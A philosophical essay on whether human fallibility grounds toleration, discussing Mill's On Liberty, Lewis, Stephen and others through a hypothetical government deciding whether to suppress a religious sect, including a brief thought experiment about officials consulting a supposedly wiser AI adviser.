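# Human fallibility as a reason for toleration, and whether confidence drawn from AI removes it

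## Toleration, error and confidence: the terms and the question

Toleration is the deliberate decision not to suppress a belief or practice that one objects to and has the power to suppress. Governments tolerate minority religions, parents tolerate a teenager's politics, and neighbours tolerate each other's music. Philosophers have given many reasons for toleration, and one of the simplest is that people who would silence a belief may be mistaken about it. This argument is easy to accept for people who have doubts, but it is less clear what it offers to people who have none, or who think they have found an adviser, such as an AI, that does not make human mistakes.

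It helps to have a case in view. Picture a government with a small religious sect under its rule. The sect runs its own schools and prints its own newspaper, and it teaches that prayer heals better than medicine and that a daughter owes her father obedience all her life. Officials think this teaching false and harmful. They could close the schools and the press tomorrow, since the law allows it and the sect is too small to resist. (Whether the state may bring a doctor to a sick child against the parents' wishes is a separate matter. The dispute concerns only what the sect may teach and print.)

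### What counts as toleration

Under the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, an agent tolerates something when it judges the thing negatively, has the power to negate it, and deliberately refrains from doing so. The government meets the first two conditions, so whether leaving the sect alone would be toleration depends on why the officials do it.

Officials who do not care what the sect teaches are not tolerating it. The philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen (2004), in *What Toleration Is*, gives the example of someone who walks past a baseball game in which he has no interest. He does not tolerate the game, but if the players annoy him by throwing the ball against his wall, he has something to tolerate. Much of what passes for toleration may be indifference of this kind. John Stuart Mill remarked in *On Liberty* (1859) that religious freedom had hardly ever existed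 in practice except where religious indifference "added its weight to the scale". Indifference is a weak support for that freedom because it disappears as soon as people begin to care.

If the officials do care, but leave the sect alone because they cannot do anything about it, they are enduring it, not tolerating it. Philosophers disagree about how much power toleration requires. For Cohen, it is enough that the agent believes she could interfere. Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, goes further and counts a powerless minority as tolerant if it would not suppress others even when it could. Philosophers disagree more sharply about groups of equal strength that leave each other alone because neither would be sure to win a fight. Forst lists this among the historical conceptions of toleration, while Bernard Williams, in *Toleration, a Political or Moral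 Question?* (1996), denies that it is toleration. These disagreements don't affect the government in the original example, which has the power to interfere and knows it.

Whether restraint counts as toleration also depends on the reason for it. Cohen's (2013) encyclopedia article *Toleration* rules out holding back from laziness or fear, or in the hope that something worse will befall the other person. His 2004 paper is stricter, requiring that restraint rest on respect for the other person or on a belief that toleration, or some component of it, is valuable. By that test, it is doubtful that a government that spared the sect only because it feared being mistaken would be tolerating it. The Internet Encyclopedia's entry is broader and counts modesty about one's own ability to judge as a good reason for toleration, along with respect for autonomy, kindness and a desire for reciprocity. The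 broader view seems better, because an official who thinks "we could be wrong about these people" and therefore leaves the schools open has objected, had the power to interfere, and deliberately refrained.

The officials can tolerate the sect and still argue against its teaching, for example by publishing pamphlets on the merits of medicine. Cohen does not count rational persuasion as interference, and he notes that a state can support one religion with taxes while tolerating another. Toleration also has limits. Forst distinguishes between things one agrees with, things one finds wrong but tolerable, and things one finds intolerable. The officials already disagree with the sect's teaching, so they have to decide whether it is tolerable or intolerable.

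### Error, doubt and warrant

Fallibilism is the view that any of our beliefs might be wrong, even those we are justified in holding. Stephen Hetherington, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005), describes it as the thesis that no belief can ever have conclusive rational support, and he applies this to the best-established claims of science as well as to common sense. Scepticism is the stronger view that we lack knowledge, or good reason for belief, on some or all subjects. Hetherington observes that most epistemologists are fallibilists and that fallibilists tend not to be sceptics. Nicholas Rescher, in *Fallibilism* (1998), draws the same distinction for natural science, where the fallibilist holds that knowledge is always provisional but not that it is unavailable.

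The difference between fallibilism and scepticism matters for toleration. A sceptic about religion thinks nobody has good reason to believe or disbelieve what the sect teaches. Such a person may well leave the sect alone, but Williams points out that sceptics no longer strongly disapprove of the beliefs, so they are not practising toleration in the strict sense. A sceptic about morals in general also has no grounds for calling toleration good, since that is itself a moral claim. An argument from error must therefore give the officials enough doubt to hold back without removing the objection that made restraint necessary. Fallibilism, unlike scepticism, allows this, because an official can consistently think that the sect is wrong, that there are good reasons for thinking so, and that this judgement might be mistaken.

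It also matters whether "I am certain" describes a feeling or a justification. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), Baron Reed distinguishes psychological certainty, where a person is supremely convinced of a belief, from epistemic certainty, where the belief has the highest possible standing as knowledge. Andrew Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Conversely, a person may have excellent support for a belief and still be nervous about it.

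Warrant is what entitles a person to rely on a belief, as distinct from how sure the person feels. An official who grew up despising the sect may feel no doubt and have very little warrant, while a paediatrician who has spent years reading trials of fever drugs may have a great deal of warrant and still say "probably". Peter Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, defines the highest level of warrant. A proposition is certain for someone who is fully warranted in believing it and has no legitimate grounds whatsoever for doubting it. Fallibilists deny that our beliefs ever meet this standard.

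Reed describes one way to state fallibilism precisely. Knowledge is fallible when the probability that a belief is true, given the person's justification for it, is less than 1. His deliberately crude example is a method of forming beliefs that has been right 90 per cent of the time, so its next result has a 90 per cent chance of being true. People still build bridges and prescribe drugs on less than conclusive grounds, and if the mere possibility of error were a reason never to act, governments could not run hospitals. Reed quotes Descartes on a "moral certainty" that is enough to regulate our behaviour even though the belief may, strictly speaking, be false.

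### What the officials might be wrong about

Whether prayer heals better than medicine is a question of fact. Researchers can compare sick children who receive a drug with sick children who do not, and the answer does not depend on anyone's values.

Whether a daughter owes her father lifelong obedience is a moral question. Facts such as how obedient daughters fare are relevant, but two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what she owes him.

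Another question is how to weigh one good or harm against another. Even if the officials are right about both the medicine and the daughters, it does not follow that they should close the schools. Closing them would spare some children a false teaching, but it would also take away teachers the children trust, set parents against the state, and put a printer out of work or in prison. A person can get everything else right and still misjudge how much harm the benefit justifies.

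These questions are more separate than they seem. The American philosopher David Lewis (1989), in *Mill and milquetoast*, notes that Mill writes of "true" and "false" opinions where an argument from costs and benefits needs "beneficial" and "harmful", and that nothing guarantees that true opinions are beneficial or false ones harmful. So the officials could have strong warrant for thinking the sect's doctrine false and almost none for thinking it dangerous. A track record on one subject also doesn't automatically carry over to another. Knowing that a method is right about medicines nine times in ten gives us little idea how often it would be right about fathers and daughters, or about whether a newspaper is worth shutting down.

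### The argument, and what confidence does to it

In its simplest form the argument from error takes three lines.

1. I may be wrong about this belief.
2. If I suppress a belief that is in fact true, the loss is grave.
3. So I should not suppress it.

The argument is incomplete because its second line includes the loss from silencing a truth but not the loss from letting a harmful falsehood spread, which is what worries the officials. Let *p* now stand for the officials' confidence that the teaching is false and harmful, *G* for the good done by suppressing it if they are right, and *L* for the loss if they are wrong. Suppression looks worthwhile when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G*), which we can call the confidence threshold. If the loss from silencing a truth is nine times the good from silencing a harmful falsehood,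 the threshold is 0.9, so officials should close the schools if they are 95 per cent sure but not if they are 80 per cent sure.

On this reading, the case for restraint weakens steadily as confidence rises and fails at some point short of complete certainty. Nobody can really put numbers on these things, but this pattern does not depend on them.

It can also fail much earlier. Lewis imagines an Inquisitor who admits he may be making a tragic mistake and accepts every cost of suppression that Mill lists. He also believes that heresy spreads by exposure and ends in eternal damnation, which is infinitely worse than any earthly harm, so even after discounting for his own uncertainty he concludes that he must suppress it. In the terms above, his *G* is so large that the threshold drops almost to nothing, and his genuine doubt makes no practical difference. However unsure a person is about the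 facts, he can still persecute if the stakes look high enough to him.

Some philosophers accept that toleration depends on doubt. According to *Tolerance And Intellectual Humility* (2010), the French moral philosopher André Comte-Sponville claims that it makes sense to consider tolerating something only if one is uncertain whether one's negative judgement of it is correct. Others disagree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, defenders of toleration value it for its connection with autonomy, peace and cooperation, not because they are unsure of their own morals. One of Cohen's cases also suggests that people can tolerate something without doubting that it is bad. A parent learns that her child smokes, tries to talk him out of it, and then goes no further because she wants him to grow into an adult who runs his own life.

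Suppose the case is the same, except that the government's officials consult an AI system they believe is wiser than any human. They describe the sect and its teaching, and the system answers that the sect is wrong. They were fairly sure of this before, and now they feel entirely sure. What do they have reason to do?

It matters what "wrong" covers, because an answer about fevers doesn't settle a question about obedience, and neither answer settles a question about closing schools. It also matters whether the officials have gained good grounds for confidence or only feel that they have. That depends on whether the system is reliable on the kind of question they asked, and whether they are in a position to know that. But suppose they take the answer to cover everything and see no reason to distrust it.

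One possible reply is that if they left the schools open only because they might have been mistaken, and they no longer think they might be, they have no reason left for restraint.

Another answer is that the reasons for toleration survive, because they never depended much on doubt. Williams describes a citizen who finds a neighbour's way of life "sinful and disgusting", warns his children away from the neighbour's children, and still thinks it inappropriate to use the power of the state against him. This citizen is sure of his judgement but is restrained by his view of what states are for. A wiser adviser who confirmed his opinion of the neighbour would not change that view.

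The last reply is that some reasons for toleration survive complete confidence and others do not. The arithmetic shows part of this once it includes the harms that suppression does whether or not the sect is wrong. Lewis mentions several: the insult of being judged unfit to hear an argument, the misery of people prevented from saying what they want to say, and a system of informers that a later ruler can use for other purposes. Call the total harm *C*. Even with *p* at 1, suppression is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *C*, so complete confidence does not by itself justify it. Lewis thought these harms were real but too small to persuade anyone who believed that souls were at stake.

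Some versions of the argument from error do not depend simply on how sure the suppressor feels. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, argued in 1686 that a right to persecute cannot be reserved for the true church, because every church believes itself the true one, and Mill held in 1859 that confidence has to be earned by facing open contradiction. A government with no doubts left is still one of many governments that feel certain, and it may or may not have let the sect reply.

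## Mill, 1859: confidence has to be earned by open contradiction

The officials in the earlier example could be entirely sure that the sect is wrong without ever having let it answer them. For the English philosopher Mill, this is the fault in their position, and greater certainty would not remove it. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, a defence of the freedom to hold and discuss any opinion, he supposes a government that agrees with its people and silences only the opinions they want silenced. He denies that even this government has the right to do so. He adds that if everyone alive but one person held the same opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them.

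### What a silenced opinion might turn out to be

If the suppressed opinion is true, Mill argues, people who reject it lose the chance to correct their error. If it is false, they lose a benefit he considers almost as great, the clearer understanding of their own belief that comes from seeing it challenged. Most often, he thinks, the accepted opinion and the forbidden one each contain part of the truth, so people need to hear both. He thinks the loss falls mainly on those who disagree with the silenced opinion. If the officials shut the sect's newspaper, the sect's members still know what they believe, while everyone else loses the chance to find out whether any of those beliefs are true.

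MIT OpenCourseWare's *John Stuart Mill wrap up* (2023), a set of lecture slides, reduces the true and false cases to a short argument about any claim *P*:

1. Suppose *P* is true. Then suppressing it leaves people who deny *P* in error, which is bad.
2. Suppose *P* is false. Then suppressing it leaves people who deny *P* knowing only their own side of the case, which is also bad.
3. So suppressing *P* is bad either way.

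This argument does not depend on how confident the officials are. If they are certain that the sect is wrong, they only move from the first line to the second. But showing that suppression does harm either way does not show that it is never worth doing. In the arithmetic used earlier, the second line adds to *C*, the harm that suppression does even when the suppressor is right, but it does not settle whether *C* is larger than *G*, the good that suppression does.

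Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, makes this point by comparing discussion to experiments on human beings. Even if such experiments produced knowledge, we could not conclude that people should be free to perform them, because they have other effects and we value other things besides knowledge. The second chapter of *On Liberty* deals almost wholly with how free discussion helps us gain knowledge, so Macleod reads it as giving the rules for one practice, discussion, which aims at truth and may occasionally have to give way to something else. He notes that Mill elsewhere opposed letting newspapers publish true reports of people's private misconduct.

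### Trusting one's "world"

In the best-known part of the chapter, Mill considers the case where the silenced opinion may be true. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility", he writes. People who suppress an opinion deny that it is true, but they can be wrong. If they refuse it a hearing because they are sure it is false, they treat their own certainty as absolute certainty.

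Mill observes that almost everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take any precautions against it or suspect that an opinion they feel very sure of might be a mistake. Absolute rulers, who rarely hear anyone contradict them, trust themselves on nearly every subject. People who are used to being corrected are more modest, but instead of doubting, they rely on whatever the people around them agree on. Mill calls this circle a person's "world", usually a party, sect, church or social class. Someone whose world takes in a whole country or century is broad-minded by comparison. The less a man trusts his own judgement, the more completely he trusts his world's, and it does not trouble him that other worlds have believed the opposite. Nor does he notice that he belongs to his world by accident, since the causes that made him an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian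 in Peking.

A modest official may therefore be no safer for the sect than an arrogant one, because self-doubt leads to toleration only if people also doubt those they rely on. The modest official would never claim to be wise about religion, but everyone at the ministry thinks the sect is wrong, so he signs the order.

A belief can be true even if someone holds it partly by accident of birth, as when a person born near a good medical school believes that fever drugs work. So Mill's remark about Peking doesn't show that beliefs people get this way are false. It does show that agreement within one's circle is weak support for a belief unless the circle has some way of finding its own mistakes. Mill goes on to describe what such a method would require.

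### Taxes, wars and newspapers

First, though, he considers a strong objection. The objector says that people have judgement so that they can use it, and the risk of using it badly is no reason not to use it at all. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should do neither. They should form their opinions carefully and impose them only when they are quite sure. But when they are sure, it would be cowardice to let a dangerous doctrine spread merely because people in less enlightened times persecuted opinions that we now think true. Absolute certainty does not exist, but there is "assurance sufficient for the purposes of human life". We assume that our opinions are true whenever we act, and we assume no more when we stop bad men from spreading bad ones.

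This objection defeats the simple argument that the officials should hold back because they may be wrong. James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill on the same grounds in 1873.

Mill replies that the censor assumes "very much more" than the tax collector. He distinguishes presuming that an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, from assuming that it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He holds that complete liberty to contradict an opinion is what justifies us in acting on it, and that human beings can have no rational assurance of being right on any other terms.

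Suppose a finance minister taxes grain, believing the poor will hardly notice. Bakers publish their prices, an opposition member reads them out in parliament, and the next year the minister may have to admit he was wrong. The tax did harm, but people could still discover it. If the minister also bans newspapers from printing the price of bread, he hears no complaints, but he can't take their absence as evidence that the tax is harmless.

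War fits the reply less well, because the people it kills can no longer argue and no later government can bring them back. So the difference between war and censorship must be that a government can fight a war and still let people say it is a mistake, not that taxes and wars are reversible while censorship is not. Governments at war often forbid such criticism, and by this argument they then lose their good reason to believe that the war is just.

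Mill supports the reply by explaining how people come to be right about anything. On any matter that is not self-evident, he says, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge it, and most of the eminent men of every past generation held opinions that we now know to be wrong. If people are nevertheless fairly rational on the whole, it must be because they can correct their mistakes. Experience alone will not correct them, because people have to argue about what most facts mean. He concludes that we can rely on human judgement only while the means of correcting it are at hand. A person's judgement deserves trust when he has listened to everything that others could say against him, kept what was just in it, and worked out what was wrong with the rest.

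Mill points out that even the Roman Catholic Church, which he calls the most intolerant of churches, hears a "devil's advocate" before declaring a dead person a saint. This is an official who argues against doing so. Mill also argues that people could not feel as sure of Newton's physics as they did if nobody had been free to question it. In the twentieth century physicists accepted Einstein's theories, which depart from Newton's at very high speeds and in strong gravity, so a government that had protected Newton from criticism in 1859 would have been protecting a theory that is only approximately correct.

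### The infallibility argument as a warning about odds

Haworth (2007), in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression*, reports that philosophers have tended to dismiss Mill's claim about infallibility. How well the claim holds up depends on how one reads it. The simplest reading is that censors are wrong more often than they expect.

Much of the chapter encourages this reading. Mill recalls that an Athenian court put Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young, and says there is every reason to think the judges honestly believed him guilty. He says the same of the priests who condemned Jesus as a blasphemer. His most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a just and gentle ruler whose own moral writings come close to Christian teaching. Marcus Aurelius authorised the persecution of Christians because he believed their religion would break the ties that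 held society together. Mill argues that anyone who favours punishing opinions should hold back unless he is wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

The examples also bear on *L*, the loss if the suppressors turn out to be wrong. Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English writer, had held that persecution does truth no lasting harm because truth always survives it. If so, *L* would be small. Mill calls Johnson's claim a pleasant falsehood and lists movements that persecutors crushed. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. The only advantage he grants truth is that people will probably rediscover it later, perhaps after centuries.

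Mill's history is a sensible but limited warning about the odds of error. He picks cases where the authorities were disastrously wrong and leaves out those where they silenced something false and dangerous, so we can't learn from his history how often such officials make mistakes. It does show that sincerity, learning and good character are no safeguard, which gives officials a reason to lower *p*, their confidence that the teaching is false and harmful. But a lower *p* can still be above the threshold for suppressing it. Someone who honestly believes that he is wiser than Marcus Aurelius, or that he has an adviser who is, can also easily escape Mill's challenge about the emperor.

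The text contains a more direct objection to this reading. Mill says that feeling sure of a doctrine is not what he calls an assumption of infallibility. He means "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side, and he condemns this even when it serves his own most solemn convictions. By that definition, an official who closes the press assumes infallibility even if he is only 70 per cent sure he is right.

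### Contradiction as the source of warrant

Mill's reply about taxes and wars suggests a better reading, in which his argument is about whether confidence is justified. Censors who forbid contradiction destroy part of their own reason for thinking they are right.

Suppose the officials begin 80 per cent sure that the sect's teaching about prayer is false. Suppose also that ten years of open argument would have a 90 per cent chance of turning up good evidence for the teaching if it were true, and no chance if it were false. If the sect prints whatever it likes for ten years and no good evidence turns up, the officials should then be about 98 per cent sure, because 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) is roughly 0.98. If they had instead closed the press and frightened everyone else into silence, they would have heard no evidence whether the teaching was true or false. They might well *feel* surer after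 a decade without opposition, but they would have no right to be more than 80 per cent sure.

This answers the tax-and-war objection. Mill says the habit of hearing objections gives people no reason to hesitate when they act, and is the only stable foundation for relying on their own opinion. He wants the officials to publish their pamphlets and send out their doctors with full conviction, as long as the sect is free to answer.

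The example also raises an objection to this reading. After ten years of free argument the officials have earned their 98 per cent, and it is hard to see why they should lose it on the day they close the press. Mill's answer is that a better truth may exist which people are not yet able to recognise, and that they will find it only if "the lists are kept open", as at a tournament where any challenger may enter. So the censor keeps what he has already learned but loses the chance to learn more. That would have been a real loss for physics in 1859, but it may be a very small one for a belief that has survived a great deal of hostile testing.

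How serious this is depends on whether knowledge requires free discussion or is only helped by it. Macleod observes that Mill seems to move between the two claims. If free discussion is necessary, warrant lapses as soon as the ban begins, however good the earlier record. If it only helps, warrant comes in degrees, and the officials may decide that they already have enough. How much it helps is then an empirical question, and the answer can change. Blasi's *Is John Stuart Mill’s On Liberty Obsolete?* (2024) raises the possibility that digital technology has unsettled some of the argument's empirical assumptions.

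A related difficulty is that the officials' reasons for believing in medicine depend little on this sect. Doctors constantly criticise each other's trials, and would go on doing so if the sect's press closed. The officials might say that they are keeping criticism and removing one bad critic. Mill rejects this defence. He says that as long as anyone who would deny a proposition is forbidden to, those who call it certain are judging "without hearing the other side". His argument is more convincing about what daughters owe their fathers than about fevers, because the people who hold the unpopular view of daughters' duties may be the only ones who can explain its appeal.

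The officials could also say that they are suppressing the opinion because it is harmful, whether or not it is true. Mill answers that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as whether it is true. The assumption of infallibility has merely moved "from one point to another". A government also cannot allow debate about whether a doctrine is useful while forbidding debate about whether it is true, because the doctrine's defenders will say that it is useful because it is true. This partly answers Lewis's complaint that true opinions need not be beneficial. The officials also need warrant for their estimate of the harm, and they can get it only by letting the sect contest that estimate.

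This argument does not work against Lewis's Inquisitor, who already admits that he may be mistaken. He would learn nothing new from a proof that he lacks rational assurance, since he never thought he needed it.

### Deciding for other people

Mill also writes that censors "have no authority to decide the question for all mankind", and he defines the assumption of infallibility as deciding a question for others. On this reading, censors are wrong to decide for everyone else, however good their own judgement is.

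Turner (2021) gives a precise version of this argument in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on Mill and free speech. People who restrict a discussion indefinitely claim to know better than everyone who will consider the question after them. Those later people will have more evidence and have seen how things turned out, and only an infallible person could know in advance that none of this would change the answer. The officials who close the press today are therefore overruling future officials as well as the sect.

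Taxes also decide things for other people, as an objector may point out, but a taxpayer who loses the argument can go on arguing, and the tax leaves him everything he needs to make up his own mind. Officials who ban a newspaper decide what its readers may consider when they make up theirs. Haworth thinks the anti-authoritarian thesis at the core of the infallibility claim survives philosophers' objections.

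If the issue is authority, the word "infallibility" still needs explaining. On Turner's version, an infallible judge would be entitled to close the question, so the argument depends on there being no such judge. It depends on this less than it seems to, because a government that claimed infallible guidance would have had to rely on its own fallible judgement to decide that the guidance was infallible. Mill describes people in this position as wanting to protect a doctrine because "they are certain that it is certain".

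The basis for the denial of authority is harder to identify. In the first chapter Mill gives up any appeal to abstract right and makes utility the final test of every ethical question, in a broad sense that includes the long-term interests of a developing human being. If the sect's right to publish rests on utility, the officials may ask why they should not weigh it case by case. Jacobson (2021), in *A Defense of Mill’s Argument for the “Practical Inseparability” of the Liberties*, argues that this misunderstands Mill. Jacobson says Mill defended free trade only as good policy, so he thought a government that restricts trade is merely misguided. But he defended free speech as a matter of rights, the moral rules that matter most for human flourishing and progress. On this reading, the falsehood, immorality or harmfulness of an opinion is never enough to justify censoring it. Macleod thinks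 Mill's moral theory leaves no room for rules without exceptions, and so expects the rule to give way now and then.

Jacobson's reading fits the chapter's tone better, since Mill calls the power to silence illegitimate and never offers to weigh particular cases, while Macleod's reading fits Mill's general philosophy better. On either reading, the officials need something far stronger than confidence that the sect is wrong.

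Neither reading protects all speech. Mill defends the freedom to profess and discuss any doctrine "as a matter of ethical conviction", however immoral others may think it. He would let a government punish someone who urged others to kill a ruler, but only if an attempt followed and was probably connected with the urging. Turner adds that in other writings Mill accepted limits on private libel, incitement to treason and threats to public peace. By this standard the sect may print that prayer heals better than medicine.

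### If the officials are right

Mill then supposes instead that the accepted opinion is true. He thinks that if nobody may dispute it, people will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

Without open contradiction, people first lose the knowledge of why their belief is true. Someone who has never met the opposing case cannot answer it, and so has no ground for preferring his own side. He may be right, but only by luck or because an authority told him. Hearing the opposing arguments from his teachers, along with the refutations, does not help much. He has to hear them from people who believe them and "do their very utmost for them". An afternoon with one of the sect's preachers might meet this requirement, while a ministry pamphlet called *Errors of the Sect* would not.

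Mill argues that without open discussion, people forget the grounds for a belief and often its meaning too. His example is Christianity in his own England. Believers sincerely say that the poor are blessed and that they should give everything they have to the poor, but they act on these sayings only as far as is customary. He is sure that it was different for the early Christians, who had to defend their faith against enemies. Teachers and learners, he writes, "go to sleep at their post" once there is no enemy in the field.

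Mill also argues that the fear of heresy does the most damage to people who are not heretics. Able but timid people stop following any line of thought that might lead to a forbidden conclusion, and nobody can measure what is lost. This can happen without legal penalties. He thought that in England the fear of losing one's livelihood silenced more people than the law did.

One objection is that a society could get these benefits with much less toleration. MIT OpenCourseWare's slides suggest banning a false opinion everywhere except in graduate seminars, so that experts can maintain their knowledge and everyone else can trust the experts. Mill knew of a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them but required everyone else to get special permission, which was hard to obtain. He replied that even then somebody has to answer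 the objections, and nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory if the objectors are not allowed to show that it isn't. He also thought that books read by the educated could not in practice be kept from everyone else.

Another question in the slides is whether most people know, by Mill's standard, that the Earth is round. It seems that we don't, because few of us could answer a well-prepared flat-earther. That is hard to accept, which suggests that it is often enough to trust people who have answered the objections. Mill's standard is more reasonable for opinions that a person has to live by. A mother in the sect's village who believes in medicine because everyone does may give in the first time a persuasive neighbour offers to pray instead. Mill predicts this when he says that beliefs without grounds tend to collapse at the slightest appearance of an argument.

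Mill doesn't measure any of this, and other things besides opposition can keep a belief alive. A nurse who sees fevers fall every day doesn't need an opponent to remind her what the drug is for. Mill partly concedes this when he says that people learn the full meaning of many truths only from personal experience. And a parent whose child died because of the sect's teaching would not think that a livelier public understanding of medicine made up for the death. The harm Mill describes is real, and it doesn't shrink as the officials become more certain. But he doesn't show that it always outweighs the good of stopping a falsehood.

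Mill has more to offer where the officials are only partly right. He thinks that popular opinions on subjects people cannot settle by observation are often true but seldom the whole truth, and that heresies are often the neglected part. When educated Europeans of the eighteenth century admired civilisation, Rousseau attacked it. Mill thinks Rousseau was further from the truth than they were but supplied what they lacked, a sense of the worth of a simple life and of the falseness in polite society. Similarly, the sect might be as wrong about fevers as the officials think and still have noticed that the hospitals leave people to die alone. An official who has correctly judged the doctrine false as a whole would have no reason to look for what it gets right. Mill admits that debate often makes partisans worse, and thinks it benefits the calmer people listening.

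### Settled questions

If opposition does so much good, agreement seems like a misfortune. Mill raises this problem himself, asking whether some people must remain in error so that others can understand the truth, and whether a truth dies as soon as everyone accepts it.

Mill answers, "I affirm no such thing". He expects the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing as mankind improves, and he thinks human well-being could almost be measured by how many important truths are no longer disputed. He regards this narrowing of disagreement as both unavoidable and necessary, and as good when the opinions are true but dangerous when they are false. Even with true opinions, people lose the understanding they gained by having to explain and defend them. He calls this loss "no trifling drawback", but grants that it does not outweigh the benefit of general agreement.

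When an accepted opinion no longer has real opponents, Mill would like teachers to find a substitute that makes the difficulties of the question as vivid to a learner as if a dissenter were pressing them and hoping to convert him. Plato's dialogues did this by showing people who had picked up the common opinions that they did not understand them. The formal disputations of medieval universities did it less well, because the disputants took their premises from authority, but they did force students to know the opposing case. Mill thought the education of his own day had nothing of the kind. He also thought a substitute took much more work than real opposition, so we should thank anyone who still disputes an accepted opinion for saving us that work.

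Mathematics is the one subject where Mill asks for no opponents, real or invented. Students of geometry learn the proofs together with the theorems, so they understand the grounds even though nobody denies them. In mathematics, Mill says, all the argument is on one side. Even in natural science, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, and people have to see why it fails, as they had to with the theory that the sun goes round the Earth. In morals, religion and politics, he estimates, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. The exception for mathematics concerns only what a student needs in order to understand, and Mill never suggests that a government could punish someone for denying a theorem.

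So Mill can welcome a settled question and still object to anyone forbidding further dispute. A question is settled when people who are free to dispute the answer no longer want to. The officials may hope that one day nobody will believe the sect, and they may work toward that with their own schools and doctors. But if they get there by closing the sect's schools, the agreement will be no evidence that they were right.

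Some critics have doubted that Mill meant this. Maurice Cowling, in *Mill and Liberalism*, accused him of something like "moral totalitarianism" and emphasized his hope for an eventual consensus. C. L. Ten, in a chapter of *Mill on Liberty* that The Victorian Web reproduces, replies that Mill would accept a consensus only if people reached it freely. The French philosopher Auguste Comte also wanted moral unity, and Mill repeatedly objected that his methods were coercive. Ten also cites the *Autobiography*, where Mill distinguishes periods in which one doctrine guides most people from periods in which the old doctrine has gone and nothing has replaced it. New opinions get a hearing easily enough in the unsettled periods, and Mill expected the teachings of *On Liberty* to be most valuable once one doctrine had come to dominate.

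Part of Mill's case is limited in time. He says diversity of opinion will be useful until mankind reaches a stage of intellectual advancement that "at present seems at an incalculable distance". People who could see every side of a question for themselves would not need opponents to point out what they had missed. But their judgement would still be warranted only if anyone who disagreed were free to say so.

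### The peoples Mill left out

The first chapter of the same book contains a much larger exception. Mill applies the principle of liberty only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". This excludes children and, for the same reason, what he calls backward states of society, where he thinks a whole people is still in its childhood. He considers despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", as long as the ruler aims at their improvement and achieves it. Until people can improve through free and equal discussion, he says, they can only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to have one. (Akbar was a Mughal emperor in India and Charlemagne a Frankish king, and Mill means rulers of exceptional ability.) He does not list the living peoples he has in mind, and says only that every nation he needs to consider passed this stage long ago.

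Mill's own second chapter contains the case against this exception. Someone has to judge that a people cannot yet learn from discussion, and that will be the ruler, who gains by the judgement. The ruled are the obvious people to contradict him, but under the exception nobody has to listen to them. The test of success comes too late to help, because a despot can show that he has improved his subjects only after ruling them for years. The ruler is deciding a question for others without hearing the other side, and Mill offers no evidence for the exception beyond his remark that early progress is very difficult.

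Mill's comparison with children does not justify his position. All adults were once children, and every generation can check whether children grow into people who can reason. Rulers had no such way to check the claim that a foreign people was in its infancy.

A footnote to the second chapter makes the lapse more surprising. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, a British under-secretary of state reportedly defined toleration as freedom of worship among Christians and blamed the toleration of Indian religions for holding back British prestige and the growth of Christianity. Mill was disgusted that a man who placed everyone outside Christianity "beyond the pale of toleration" could hold high office. He saw what was wrong with the under-secretary's religious certainty, but took his own certainty about which peoples were ready for argument to be plain fact.

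The exception matters because anyone can accept all of the second chapter and still invoke it. The officials might agree that only free contradiction can justify confidence in an opinion, then add that the sect's members, brought up to obey their fathers in everything, cannot yet weigh an argument. They could say they were closing the schools to make free discussion possible later.

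## Stephen, Morley and Holmes, 1873 to 1919: can someone who is certain have reason to tolerate?

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer, went to India in 1869 to sit on the Viceroy's Council, which made laws for British India. There he helped to govern some of the people whom Mill thought unready for free discussion, and he came home about two and a half years later with a low opinion of Mill's principle of liberty. If the emperor Akbar could rightly coerce Indian princes to improve them, he asked, what made an ignorant English shopkeeper any less fit for the same treatment? Stephen found no clear line between people who can learn from argument and people who cannot. He therefore rejected Mill's principle, though the lack of a clear line could also have been a reason to reject only the exception Mill made for people he thought unready.

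Stephen's *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* began as unsigned newspaper articles and was published as a book in March 1873. Stuart Warner's foreword, in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), presents him as a utilitarian who valued liberty for what it does for society. Stephen refused to give a simple rule about which liberties a government must respect, and wanted to compare the advantages of compulsion and liberty case by case.

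### Certainty without infallibility

The second chapter attacks Mill's claim that all silencing of discussion assumes infallibility. Stephen replies that people can be rationally sure of countless things without claiming to be infallible, even if no one is free to contradict them. His example is the existence of "London Bridge and the river Thames". He says a law against denying that they exist would be foolish, and a government has plenty of reasons not to pass one, but the law would neither weaken the proof that they exist nor amount to a claim of infallibility.

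A woman who remembers locking her front door this morning can be sure she did without thinking that she never forgets anything. In the same way, Stephen says, a government that suppresses an opinion on good evidence claims at most to be right in that case. He thinks only evidence connects a belief with its truth, so a strong feeling is not enough.

Stephen argues that when the evidence is poor, the government can silence an opinion without calling it false. In his view, Henry VIII and Elizabeth I restricted religious controversy because they feared a civil war, whatever they thought of the doctrines. He adds that the law may punish someone for publishing a true story that a respectable old gentleman led an immoral life in his youth.

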